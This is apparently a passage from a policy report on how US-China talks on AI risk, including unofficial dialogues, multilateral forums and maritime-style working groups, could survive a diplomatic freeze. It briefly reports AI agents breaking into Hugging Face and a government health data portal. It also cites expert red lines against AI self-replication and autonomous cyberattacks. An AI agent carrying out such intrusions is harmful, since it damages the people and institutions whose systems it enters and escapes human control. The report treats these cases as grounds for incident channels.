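Other unofficial talks provide better evidence from the months when relations were worst. One series on the digital economy held sessions by Zoom on 19 December 2022 and 13 February 2023, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2023). The second session came nine days after an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon, and the agenda included semiconductors, one of the most contentious subjects in the relationship. In April 2023, Renmin University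 in Beijing and Yale held two rounds of talks on AI and other new technologies, according to Renmin University of China (2023).

The Venice round (CISS 2024) met less than three months after Beijing suspended the official arms control talks in a dispute over Taiwan. CISS and the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, held a separate online dialogue on 3 April 2025 (CISS 2025), the day after Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world.

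Apart from the first round in Beijing, every dated round took place online or in a third country, so neither government could stop one by refusing visas to the visitors. To stop one, a government would have had to keep its own citizens from taking part. But Xiao Qian said the talks became harder whenever more sanctions came out. Most of those sanctions came from Washington and concerned technology, which points to a danger other than a Taiwan freeze.

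### AI scientists and companies

The Brookings dialogue deals mainly with armed forces, while the International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together people who study and build the most advanced AI systems. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. The participants wanted governments to require registration of the most capable models, and wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

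At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss. The signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Fu Ying. In Venice that September, the group called on states to agree on emergency preparations, under which national authorities would register models, report incidents and plan for disasters. This proposal resembles the incident channel that the two governments announced two years later, but goes further. A fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, focused on keeping advanced systems under human control.

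These statements do not bind any government or company, and few of the signers could stop a model from crossing a red line. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 crossed the red line on cyberattacks, or came close, depending on how one counts the damage. But the statements show that leading Chinese scientists will publicly support specific limits, so American officials cannot easily dismiss such limits as a purely Western idea. Xiao argues that experts at these meetings are already discussing many of the technical questions, and that the main obstacles are political.

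Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft, has taken part in talks with people from Tsinghua and major Chinese AI companies. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of May 2026, lists safety measures for advanced models and strategic stability among the subjects. Little else about these talks is public, so outsiders cannot judge how often the participants meet or what they have achieved. Company engineers are more useful contacts than most professors because companies keep the logs that would explain an AI incident.

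The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs led the Chinese side at the third meeting of another series, which is more official in character. The meeting was held by video on 28 February 2025. The delegation included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, according to Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully*. Xue had also signed the red lines in Beijing.

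Several of these series involve the same Chinese participants, and CISS runs dialogues with both Brookings and Carnegie. Xiao Qian described a pool of 20 to 30 Chinese experts behind the Brookings dialogue. There are therefore fewer independent channels than the number of Track 2 talks on AI suggests. To stop the talks, Beijing would need to instruct only a few institutions and perhaps a few dozen people.

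### Nuclear scientists since 1988

Unofficial talks on nuclear weapons have a longer record. In 1988 the Committee on International Security and Arms Control of the US National Academy of Sciences began private discussions with a group of Chinese scientists, some of whom had worked on China's nuclear weapons. The committee had run a similar exchange with Soviet scientists since 1981. The American and Chinese groups were still cooperating in 2008, when they published a bilingual glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms.

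The exchange is good evidence that unofficial talks can last for decades. It does not show that they would continue through the worst months of a Taiwan crisis, because it is uncertain whether the participants met between the visa decision of May 1995 and the missile launches of March 1996.

The scientists' dialogue has a discouraging record of leading to official talks. After two decades of it, the two governments had barely begun to discuss nuclear strategy themselves. Experts can keep discussing a subject and agree on terminology, but a government that does not want to negotiate can let them continue indefinitely without opening talks of its own.

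A separate exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories was more practical and ended much sooner. From the mid-1990s, scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked with the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, and with other Chinese institutes. They studied how to guard and keep track of nuclear material, and in 1998 they demonstrated equipment for doing so in Beijing. Because these scientists worked for state laboratories, the exchange was closer to an official programme than to Track 2.

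In 1999 a US House committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs and treated scientific exchanges as an opportunity for spies. Congress tightened the rules on foreign visitors to the laboratories, which ended the joint work. Scholars at Stanford, including Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had chaired the National Academy's committee, published an assessment that year disputing much of the Cox report's evidence, but it did not revive the exchange. The two governments eventually returned to the subject through official agreements and opened a joint nuclear security centre in Beijing in 2016.

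Taiwan had nothing to do with this ending. The expertise that made the scientists' work valuable also made them suspect. Engineers at leading AI companies are in a similar position. Xiao describes an argument in Washington in 2026 over whether Chinese companies had copied abilities from American models by distillation (training one model on another's answers). Such an accusation against a participant could end a dialogue between engineers even if Beijing wanted it to continue.

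### How a finding reaches a government

A different group of Americans and Chinese met in Thailand in May 2024, the same week as the official talks in Geneva. Its American participants were unusually open about their methods in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. One of them was Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had directed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

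In one exercise, an algorithm's error caused a weapon to kill a pilot from another country. The countries were invented, but the participants soon saw that if this happened between the real ones in a tense period, nobody would believe the death was an accident unless the weapon's owner could show how carefully it had tested the system. The group therefore began to draft standards for testing, and for an investigation that the other country could trust even if it was not allowed to take part.

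The American team met officials from the Pentagon's policy and technology offices before leaving for Thailand and planned to meet them again after returning. These contacts can be informal, and one former senior official described briefing old colleagues over a beer. The official hoped the Chinese participants did something similar, and assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect intelligence. The official welcomed this because an intelligence report might reach the Chinese government faster.

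Serving officials must then be willing to propose the idea to their leaders. A participant in the Thailand meeting believed that without Track 2 talks, AI would probably not have been among the seven subjects listed for the November 2023 summit, because officials first had to feel comfortable recommending it. The participant has a stake in the talks, but this is a believable account of how unofficial work could matter.

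Karman Lucero of Yale argues in Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* that experts may become useful again once leaders have agreed on a principle. Two presidents can agree on a rule about autonomous weapons, but each military still has to work out how to apply it, and unofficial talks can show how the other side might do so.

The idea can get lost at any of these stages. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had held nine rounds by the time the governments met in Geneva, yet the two government delegations arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Ryan Hass of Brookings, speaking in its *From Geneva* (2026), called the official meeting "shambolic" and blamed a lack of diplomatic preparation.

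During a freeze, experts can still meet, and each team can still brief its own government. American officials might listen more carefully to returning scholars when their own diplomats have nobody to talk to. But an American official who liked a proposal would have no counterpart to offer it to. The Chinese experts might no longer know what their government would accept, and their safest choice would be to repeat its public position. A draft testing standard could wait for the freeze to end, but engineers might have to rewrite much of it after a year or more.

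### The limits, and what the organisers say

These talks cannot replace a warning line. If an American AI agent entered a hospital network in Shanghai, a professor at Stanford could email a colleague at Tsinghua within minutes. The colleague would then have to find the right official and persuade him that the message was true. The official would not know whether the professor spoke for the company that built the agent, for the White House or only for himself.

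David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, says that Track 2 talks explore ideas but cannot make policy, and that they never have more access than official talks. He sees the "total deniability" they give governments as an advantage, because experts can try out a compromise without committing anyone. Deniability is useful for discussing definitions, but it is a defect in a warning, because the recipient needs to know that the sender's government stands behind it.

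Some organisers want official channels for this reason. After a conference on relations with China, the National Committee on American Foreign Policy called for high-level channels for AI incidents and for institutions that could survive political transitions, though these recommendations are its rapporteurs' notes and not a consensus (NCAFP 2026). In China-US Focus in June 2024, Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute argued that talks led by non-governmental groups will do more for security than official meetings, because the two governments want such different things from AI. He may be right about research and definitions, but a private group cannot order a military or a company to stop anything.

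Chinese participants also have less freedom than Americans. Scholars at state universities generally need approval to travel abroad for such meetings, and retired officers face even closer control. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Lucero, writing in 2024, thought that few Chinese AI experts would dare to contradict national policy. Experts can still argue about matters where the leadership has not taken a firm position. In January 2026 Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences publicly called for reviving the official AI talks, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The presidents agreed to new talks in May.

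Private meetings do not guarantee mutual understanding either. When Shanahan's group discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant suggested that 75 per cent safety would be enough. When the Americans objected, he asked whether the loss was "one dead American". He may have been joking. The former official who recalled the exchange still thought that such talks had persuaded the Chinese side to move from general principles to details.

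On the American side, the obstacles are mostly legal. A 2020 presidential proclamation bars many graduate students and researchers with ties to China's military technology programmes from entering the United States on student and exchange visas. The Commerce Department has restricted exports to Zhu Qichao's university since 2015, and those controls can cover technical information as well as equipment. An American engineer may discuss published research with its staff but has to be careful about anything else. Meeting in Munich or Bali avoids the visa problem, but the export rules still apply. Xiao adds that researchers may fear that attending in good faith will make future travel harder.

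The most serious limit on unofficial dialogues about AI is their lack of access to incident data. An unofficial group learns only what a company or government chooses to publish, often weeks after the event. That can be enough for a review. The Hugging Face intrusion would be a good case to study because, as Xiao notes, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain agents built with American models. Engineers from the two countries could compare how each system behaved without access to any secrets. They could not have done this on the day of the attack, when only a few companies, their lawyers and the security services had the relevant facts.

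Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies, universities and safety researchers understand the most advanced AI, while governments decide policy and handle crises. In her panel remarks, she still supported talks outside government, arguing that when governments are not ready to discuss a subject directly, academics and think tanks should prepare for the day when they are.

### Adding serving officials

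Track 1.5 talks can narrow that gap because serving officials hear the experts directly and can judge which ideas might interest their superiors. The South China Morning Post reported in early 2024 that both Track 2 and Track 1.5 talks often prepare the way for formal negotiations. Nearly all the evidence on AI talks concerns Track 2, the organizers' own label for the series described above. Some Track 1.5 meetings on AI may have taken place without publicity.

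An official's presence makes a remark more valuable because the other side can assume that the official's ministry has at least heard the idea. But it also makes a dialogue easier to disrupt, since a government can show displeasure by keeping its officials at home, without cancelling anything or explaining itself. Chinese officers did much the same in 2010, when they stayed away from a conference at the US Naval War College after an arms sale. Washington can also withdraw. The Pacific Forum's Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons ended in 2019, after about fifteen years, when the US government stopped supporting it.

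Organisers could plan for the officials' absence. If universities or think tanks set the schedule, pay for the meetings and supply most of the participants, a Track 1.5 dialogue can continue as Track 2 when the officials stay away. It would lose much of its influence during the freeze, but the specialists would still know one another and have current definitions and scenarios when the officials returned. If a ministry paid for the meetings or issued the invitations, the officials' absence would probably end the dialogue.

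## AI risk talks inside multilateral forums

Beijing and Washington would each lose more by abandoning AI risk talks in a multilateral forum than by abandoning bilateral ones, because a government that skips a forum also offends the host and loses its say in what the other members decide. A forum also brings American and Chinese officials to the same building, usually on dates that a third party has set, so they can talk during a freeze without either government having to announce that it has resumed anything.

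### The Nuclear Security Summit of April 2010

In April 2010 Barack Obama brought leaders to Washington to discuss how to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. More than 40 countries and international organisations were due to attend, according to Shine's *China-US ties on mend*. In January China had halted military exchanges with the United States over an arms sale to Taiwan, and Obama had angered it again in February by receiving the Dalai Lama. Many observers expected Beijing to show its displeasure by sending a lower-level delegation, the Press Herald reported, but on 1 April China announced that President Hu Jintao would attend.

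The 2010 nuclear summit gave Hu a reason to visit the United States that was unrelated to the two countries' disputes over Taiwan and Tibet. According to CBS News' *China Leader to Attend U.S. Nuke Summit*, a Chinese spokesman called the summit an important multilateral meeting and spoke about nuclear terrorism, but would not say whether Hu would see Obama alone. The two presidents did meet on 12 April. Capital FM's *Hu to attend nuclear summit* (2010) had described the summit as their first opportunity to meet since the disputes.

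Hu may have come because relations were already improving. Pacific Forum (2010) took the announcement as a sign that Beijing was becoming pragmatic again, and Carnegie Endowment (2010) pointed out that China had halted only a "portion" of its military exchanges. Those exchanges remained disrupted into the autumn despite his visit.

The summit did help with nuclear security. China used it to announce plans for a nuclear security training centre, and the two governments signed an agreement on the centre in January 2011. An AI forum might likewise start a joint AI project during a freeze, but it probably would not revive whatever Beijing had suspended in other areas.

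### Meetings at the margins, 2022–23

The freeze of August 2022 was a harder test. China published its eight measures while both countries were attending a month-long review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in New York, and neither delegation left. The foreign ministers, Antony Blinken and Wang Yi, were in Phnom Penh that day for meetings of Southeast Asian countries and their partners, but held no talks with each other. They met seven weeks later, during the UN General Assembly. They met again at the Munich Security Conference in February 2023, two weeks after the United States shot down the Chinese balloon, even though Blinken had postponed his trip to Beijing.

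Defence ministers had less consistent contact. Lloyd Austin and Wei Fenghe talked in Cambodia in November 2022, at a meeting of Asian defence ministers. The following June, Wei's successor shook Austin's hand at a conference in Singapore but refused to hold a meeting.

The climate talks are a closer parallel to AI because Beijing had suspended them. The climate envoys, John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, both had to be in Egypt in November 2022 for the annual UN climate conference. They spoke informally there, but formal talks resumed only after Biden and Xi met in Bali. The conference let the envoys keep in touch, but they still needed their leaders' permission to negotiate.

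The P5 process offers the best evidence that American and Chinese specialists can discuss a dangerous technology during a freeze. It brings together officials from the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. On 13 and 14 June 2023 the United States, which held the chair, brought working-level experts from all five to Cairo to discuss nuclear doctrines and how to reduce the risk of war. China took part less than two weeks after its defence minister had refused to meet his US counterpart, Lloyd Austin, and five months before it held bilateral arms control consultations with Washington. But the Cairo meeting produced no agreement, and Russia's presence during the war in Ukraine made candid discussion difficult.

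Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has proposed bringing other nuclear powers into the Lima commitment on human control of nuclear weapons, according to AI Safety in China. The P5 process would be an obvious place to try. Britain and France made a similar commitment alongside the United States in 2022, which leaves Russia as the only P5 member without one.

### The AI summits

The first international summit on AI safety also took place during the freeze. Britain held it at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, two weeks before Biden and Xi agreed to reopen the military talks. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, and the United States sent its vice-president and commerce secretary. Both countries signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. On the second day, Britain gathered a smaller group of governments and companies, without China,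 to discuss testing models before release.

Later summits moved away from safety. In Seoul in May 2024, China joined the ministers' session but did not sign their statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the declaration but the United States refused. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, which dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said there that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. That summer, Brookings published a briefing guide titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

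These summits have no permanent secretariat, and each host writes a new agenda, so nobody can pass on a message between meetings. They produced a regular scientific review, the International AI Safety Report, which sorts the risks of advanced AI into misuse, malfunction and harm to society. Xiao suggests organising the bilateral dialogue around those three categories. Officials could use the categories during a freeze without each other's permission.

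### The United Nations

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, both without a vote. The United States proposed the March resolution, on safe and trustworthy AI, and China proposed the July one, on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Each country co-sponsored the other's text. The Chinese resolution passed about two weeks before Beijing suspended the arms control talks because of Taiwan. Neither resolution is binding or sets up further joint work between American and Chinese officials.

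In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies, both limited to civilian AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, with no more than two from any country. When the Assembly approved the members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. According to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the experts were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity. They can therefore keep working through a bilateral freeze, but they cannot speak for either government.

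The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, gives every government an equal seat. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where the panel presented a report it had completed in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that China sent its ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Jia Guide, who called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and promoted China's governance initiative.

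The Dialogue is unlikely to become a place for urgent warnings. It meets in public for only two days. In written submissions before the meeting, most governments put help with building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The Dialogue's civilian mandate also excludes incidents involving nuclear command systems, the ones both presidents would most need to hear about.

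*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a separate AI commission, which the UN launched the same week, includes executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Contacts between these companies could be useful after an incident, but the commission's task is to widen access to AI, and its members are too senior to compare logs.

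### APEC in 2026

APEC's 21 members send officials to meetings several times a year, and their leaders meet each autumn. According to the Tribune's *US participates in first APEC 2026 senior officials' meeting in Guangzhou* (2026), APEC's decisions need consensus and its commitments are voluntary. Taiwan is a member under the name Chinese Taipei.

China chaired APEC in 2026 and put AI high on the agenda. *APEC ministers adopt Chengdu Statement on digital and AI cooperation* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports that ministers meeting in Chengdu in July called for closer policy dialogue and for sharing good practice against misuse. At an AI forum the next day, members made the more useful commitment to hold AI policy dialogues during the full meetings of APEC's Digital Economy Steering Group (Cyberspace Administration of China, *APEC人工智能高级别论坛关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明*, 2026). This gives American and Chinese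 officials who work on AI a recurring reason to attend the same meetings.

The United States has shown more interest in subjects other than AI. Its listed priorities for the officials' meetings in Dalian in August included agriculture, energy, transport, fisheries, health and food security, but not AI, according to Tulsa Today's *U.S. Participates in Third APEC* (2026).

The Shenzhen Outlook, the APEC leaders' text of 19 November, contains little about AI risk. ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) found that its section on governing AI did little more than praise APEC's own discussions. The leaders also asked members to deal with malicious uses of AI, according to UDN's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026). The night before, Taiwan's delegation told reporters that members were still arguing over words, including "AI" and "SI", but warned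 against reading this simply as a fight between Washington and Beijing. Members agreed on the text three days after Washington tightened its rules on advanced chips.

More happened in side meetings than in the summit itself. Trump and Xi held their own meeting and also met Russian President Vladimir Putin for talks that covered nuclear arsenals. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had inferred in September that the two governments timed their next AI exchange to coincide with APEC. If so, APEC's schedule was already influencing the timing of bilateral talks.

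In 2026 China was hosting APEC and the United States was hosting the G20, and each had promised to support the other's summit, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. This gave both meetings unusual protection, because if Xi snubbed the G20 in Miami, Trump would no longer be bound to support APEC in Shenzhen, and vice versa. Vietnam takes over APEC and Britain the G20 in 2027, so that bargain will no longer protect either meeting. An American president can also leave early, as Trump did in 2025, when he went home before the APEC summit began, according to Business Recorder (2025).

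Taiwan's membership in APEC is a further complication. Beijing has sat with Taiwanese delegates there since 1991, so their presence alone is unlikely to keep it from attending. In a crisis, though, the two sides could easily fight over who represents Taiwan or what a document calls it, and that could delay the meetings that were supposed to keep US–China talks going.

### The safety institutes

The people best qualified to discuss an AI incident work in government testing bodies. In 2024, several governments connected these bodies through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union. The members have tested models together and compared their methods. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the name and made it a network for measurement, evaluation and science.

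China was not a founding member of the network and does not seem to have joined since. Its own body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, brings together several research institutions. The network's members can discuss sensitive test results partly because they are mostly American allies and partners, and they would probably share less if China joined. Britain or Singapore could instead invite Chinese testers to a single exercise on a model that is already public.

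| Forum | American and Chinese participation | Urgent or confidential messages | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Both, from vice-minister to vice-president | No one to pass them on | Next summit due in Switzerland in 2027 |
| UN resolutions of 2024 | Each co-sponsored the other's | None | Non-binding, with no joint work |
| UN scientific panel | Individual experts; Washington voted against the membership | None | First report presented in July |
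| UN Global Dialogue | Open to both; China sent an ambassador | None; sessions are public | Next session due in New York in 2027 |
| APEC | Both, from working officials to presidents | Private talks at the margins only | AI dialogues promised at steering group meetings |
| Safety institutes' network | United States only | Some private sharing among members | China outside |

### What a forum could do for the two governments

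None of these forums can carry a warning today, but one of them could take over part of the work.

The easiest part is a common form for reporting incidents. Many governments need the same form because AI accidents can affect countries other than the US and China. After the Hugging Face break-in, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a reporting framework with 29 items, but China does not belong to the OECD and had no vote on it. APEC's steering group could adapt a shorter version with the time of the incident, the kind of system, the kind of network it entered, whether it is still running, and what the recipient should do. Once the members had published the form, it would remain available during a freeze,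 but the sender would still need someone to send it to.

A neutral secretariat could relay warnings about AI incidents between the United States and China when direct talks are frozen. Governments adopted a similar arrangement for nuclear accidents in a 1986 convention, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. A country whose accident could spread significant radiation across a border must promptly notify the countries at risk, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and can mark further details as confidential. Each party names a contact point reachable at any hour. China and the United States both belong to the convention.

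An AI relay could copy most of this. Suppose again that an American agent has entered a hospital network in Shanghai. An American duty officer fills in the form and attaches a file of technical details that only the Chinese contact point can decrypt. The secretariat checks that the message comes from the right office, records the time and forwards it. A Chinese duty officer confirms receipt to the secretariat. During a freeze, answering a Singaporean or Swiss secretariat may be easier to justify to a superior than taking a call from the Pentagon. If nobody confirms, the secretariat can try another Chinese office, and Washington at least learns that the warning has not arrived.

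Xiao recommends starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies of both countries, and a relay through an intermediary would need them too. A relay would be slower than a phone call, and each follow-up question would also have to go through the intermediary, so it would work better as a backup than as the main channel. Neither government has publicly asked for an intermediary, and the channel Bessent described in November is direct.

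A fixed side meeting would handle work that forms cannot, such as reviewing an incident afterwards. American and Chinese specialists could meet for an hour whenever the APEC steering group gathers, usually twice a year, under a standing agenda. The Chinese delegation might attend the main session but skip the side meeting, as China's defence minister did in Singapore. Organisers could make that harder by putting incident review on the steering group's own agenda, with a third country as chair. The two delegations could then continue in private if they wished.

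### Objections and replies

Multilateral bodies are slow, which is a good reason not to negotiate an AI treaty in one during a crisis. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the UN General Assembly, told an audience in Geneva that finding agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible", Stokel-Walker reports. But relaying messages between the US and China needs only their consent and a willing host, and the two governments could settle the rules beforehand.

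Secrecy is more difficult. Trump does not want to share much with China even in private. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said after the September summit, according to CBS News. Encryption can hide the technical details from a secretariat, but its staff would still know that Washington had sent an urgent message, and a leak of that fact alone could cause alarm during a Taiwan crisis. Export controls can also force a forum to exclude participants. In 2019 FIRST, a worldwide association of computer emergency teams, suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of American restrictions, and so continued without one of its most important participants. An AI relay would need a clear American legal exemption for incident warnings before it opened.

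Washington's distrust of UN bodies rules out some hosts. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, so it no longer receives that body's disease warnings as a member. It could also withdraw from an AI secretariat inside the UN after a change of president or political mood. Beijing wants the UN at the centre and has also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xiao notes that some in Washington see the new organization as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. A relay in Shanghai would be unacceptable to the Americans, as one in Washington would be to the Chinese.

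According to a summary by AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said that China would not accept a passive role in frameworks defined by the United States alone, and that AI governance could not become a closed club of a few technological powers. A small office in Singapore or Switzerland, using a form that all of APEC had discussed, would partly meet both governments' objections. It would still depend on its host country, which both sides would pressure in a Taiwan crisis.

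### When the forum meets but the two sides do not talk

Forums almost always survive a freeze, which makes it easy to overestimate how well this design would work. Both governments go to the UN and APEC to win over other countries, and a quarrel gives each a stronger reason to attend. Attendance is therefore poor evidence that American and Chinese specialists are talking to each other. In June 2023 China attended both the defence conference in Singapore and the nuclear experts' meeting in Cairo, but its officials met Americans to discuss how to avoid a war only in Cairo.

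The difference may be that Austin had to get Beijing's separate agreement to a bilateral meeting in Singapore, while in Cairo the discussion was itself the meeting, so China could have avoided it only by leaving its chair empty in front of Russia, Britain and France. An AI session that third countries also attend should be harder to skip for the same reason, but its participants will say less about their own systems. The two governments could accept that tradeoff when discussing definitions and reporting forms, but they would still need a private line to share the logs of a live intrusion.

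## Standing technical working groups and the maritime safety model

American and Chinese specialists would say little about their own AI systems with third countries in the room. They could say more in a standing bilateral working group, but Beijing could stop such a group more easily than a multilateral one. The best precedent is the MMCA, the maritime safety agreement between the two militaries, and at least one detailed proposal for AI copies its format.

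### How the MMCA works

Defence ministers William Cohen and Chi Haotian signed the agreement in Beijing on 19 January 1998, less than two years after the Taiwan Strait missile crisis. The *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (U.S. Department of Defense and Chinese Ministry of National Defense, 1998) has nine short articles and provides for three kinds of meeting.

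The annual meeting lasts two or three days, and the countries take turns hosting it. An admiral or general leads each delegation, which includes defence and foreign ministry officials as well as officers who work at sea. Working groups of specialists study topics assigned at one annual meeting and report back at the next. Either side can propose a special meeting on a particular problem, but the other has to agree.

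In practice, the two sides set the working groups' topics for the following year at the annual meeting, as they did in Shanghai in November 2026. If a freeze began in January 2027, their specialists would already have an agreed list of topics to prepare.

Several clauses affect how the MMCA works in a crisis. The two sides must agree on the agenda, so either can hold up a meeting by objecting to a topic. They keep the details of their discussions private and release only a summary that both delegation heads have signed, an arrangement that would also suit a review of an AI incident. A government that cannot attend must tell the other in writing, but it need not give a reason or offer another date. To leave the agreement, it must give three months' notice. China can therefore skip meetings for years and remain a party.

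Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, a Vietnamese website on the South China Sea, reports that critics complain the MMCA is not legally binding and can be interrupted by politics. The text uses the language of obligation but sets no penalty for skipping meetings, so the critics are right that it isn't binding in practice.

### Attendance since 1998

The United States and China did not always meet regularly under the agreement, although U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2021) stated after a video session in December 2021 that they had done so since 1998. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (2002), they did not hold their third annual meeting until April 2002, more than four years after signing.

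Two crises unrelated to Taiwan had occurred in the meantime. NATO aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and in April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. China detained the plane's 24 crew members for 11 days. Kan records that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld then ruled out visits to China by American ships and aircraft and approved other military contacts case by case. Washington was therefore partly responsible for the limited military contact that year.

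The two militaries did use the clause on special meetings. They met in Guam in September 2001 to discuss the collision, and in Beijing in August 2009 after Chinese vessels harassed American surveillance ships. Each meeting came about five months after the events that prompted it, which would be late for an AI incident.

| Date | What happened | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | Ministers signed the agreement | Relations improving after the missile crisis |
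| April 2002 | Third annual meeting, in Shanghai | A year after the aircraft collision |
| October 2007 | China refused to meet | Arms sales to Taiwan |
| October 2010 | Annual meeting in Honolulu | 8½ months after an arms sale |
| November 2015 | Talks in Hawaii | Disputes in the South China Sea |
| December 2020 | China did not appear for a video meeting | Dispute over the agenda |
| December 2021 | Working group and annual session by video | First session after the missed meeting |
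| August 2022 | China cancelled the meetings | Pelosi's visit |
| April 2024 | Working group resumed | Five months after the leaders' agreement |
| November 2024 | Annual meeting in Qingdao | Less than two weeks after an arms sale |
| April 2025 | Working group | Steep new American tariffs |
| November 2025 | Working group and annual meeting in Hawaii | Trade tensions easing |
| May 2026 | Working group in Hawaii | Large arms package pending |
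| November 2026 | Working group and annual meeting in Shanghai | Same week as the Shenzhen summit |

The missed meeting of 2020 shows how the agreement's procedures can cause disputes. The agreement requires consensus on topics, which supports China's complaint that the agenda was unsettled, but it also requires a delegation that cannot attend to say so in writing. Both governments could therefore cite a clause, with no third party to whom they could appeal.

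Since April 2024 the meetings have taken place twice a year, as scheduled. The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says* describes the April 2025 round as the first working-level military meeting of Trump's second term. After the $11.1 billion arms sale of December 2025, the next round took place on time. In May 2026, Chinese officers flew to Hawaii for the working group even though China was reportedly holding up a visit by Elbridge Colby over the pending arms package.

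In 2022 Beijing had done the opposite, cutting the specialists' meetings and keeping the presidents'. The change may have come because the working group now has the leaders' explicit approval. The Chinese navy described both meetings in 2026 as carrying out the presidents' consensus, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026) and its report on the Shanghai meeting. An officer who cancelled the meetings would be contradicting Xi, at least while relations between the leaders stayed good, but that protection would end if Xi changed his mind.

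It is harder to tell whether the meetings do much good. At the November 2025 round in Hawaii, the two sides reviewed what the Chinese navy called "typical cases" of encounters between their ships and aircraft. *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (Heraldez, 2025) describes the talks as discussions between operators. The American participants came from the Indo-Pacific Command, the Pacific Fleet, the Pacific Air Forces and the Coast Guard, and these are the right people to discuss a near miss. But China also used the occasion to denounce American patrols, as it did again in May 2026.

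Kan describes a sceptical view of all such talks, in which the two militaries mainly have competing interests and misunderstand each other less than optimists suppose. American ships sail where China does not want them, and reviewing cases will not change that. Yet pilots on both sides still want to avoid collisions. AI specialists are in a similar position, because their governments compete over chips and models but neither wants an AI agent running out of control in a hospital.

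### The encounter rules when the meetings stopped

The annual meeting also reviews a separate document, the Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters. The two defence ministries signed the first part, on ships, in November 2014 and added rules for aircraft in September 2015. Under the rules, crews should keep a safe distance, identify themselves by radio, and avoid actions that look like preparation for an attack, such as pointing weapons at the other ship. Pilots should also avoid rude language and gestures.

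Some accounts, including UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, confuse these bilateral rules with the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. More than twenty navies adopted that code in April 2014, and the bilateral rules draw on it. The Chinese navy has said that the bilateral rules are the document under review. The difference matters in a freeze because China could not suspend the multinational code by cancelling a meeting with the United States.

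The bilateral rules seem to have stayed in force between August 2022 and April 2024. Beijing's list of cancellations included the MMCA meetings but not the rules, and neither government is known to have withdrawn from them. When the annual meeting resumed in Qingdao, the two sides immediately resumed assessing how well each had followed the rules. Crews could also apply the rules without any contact between the ministries.

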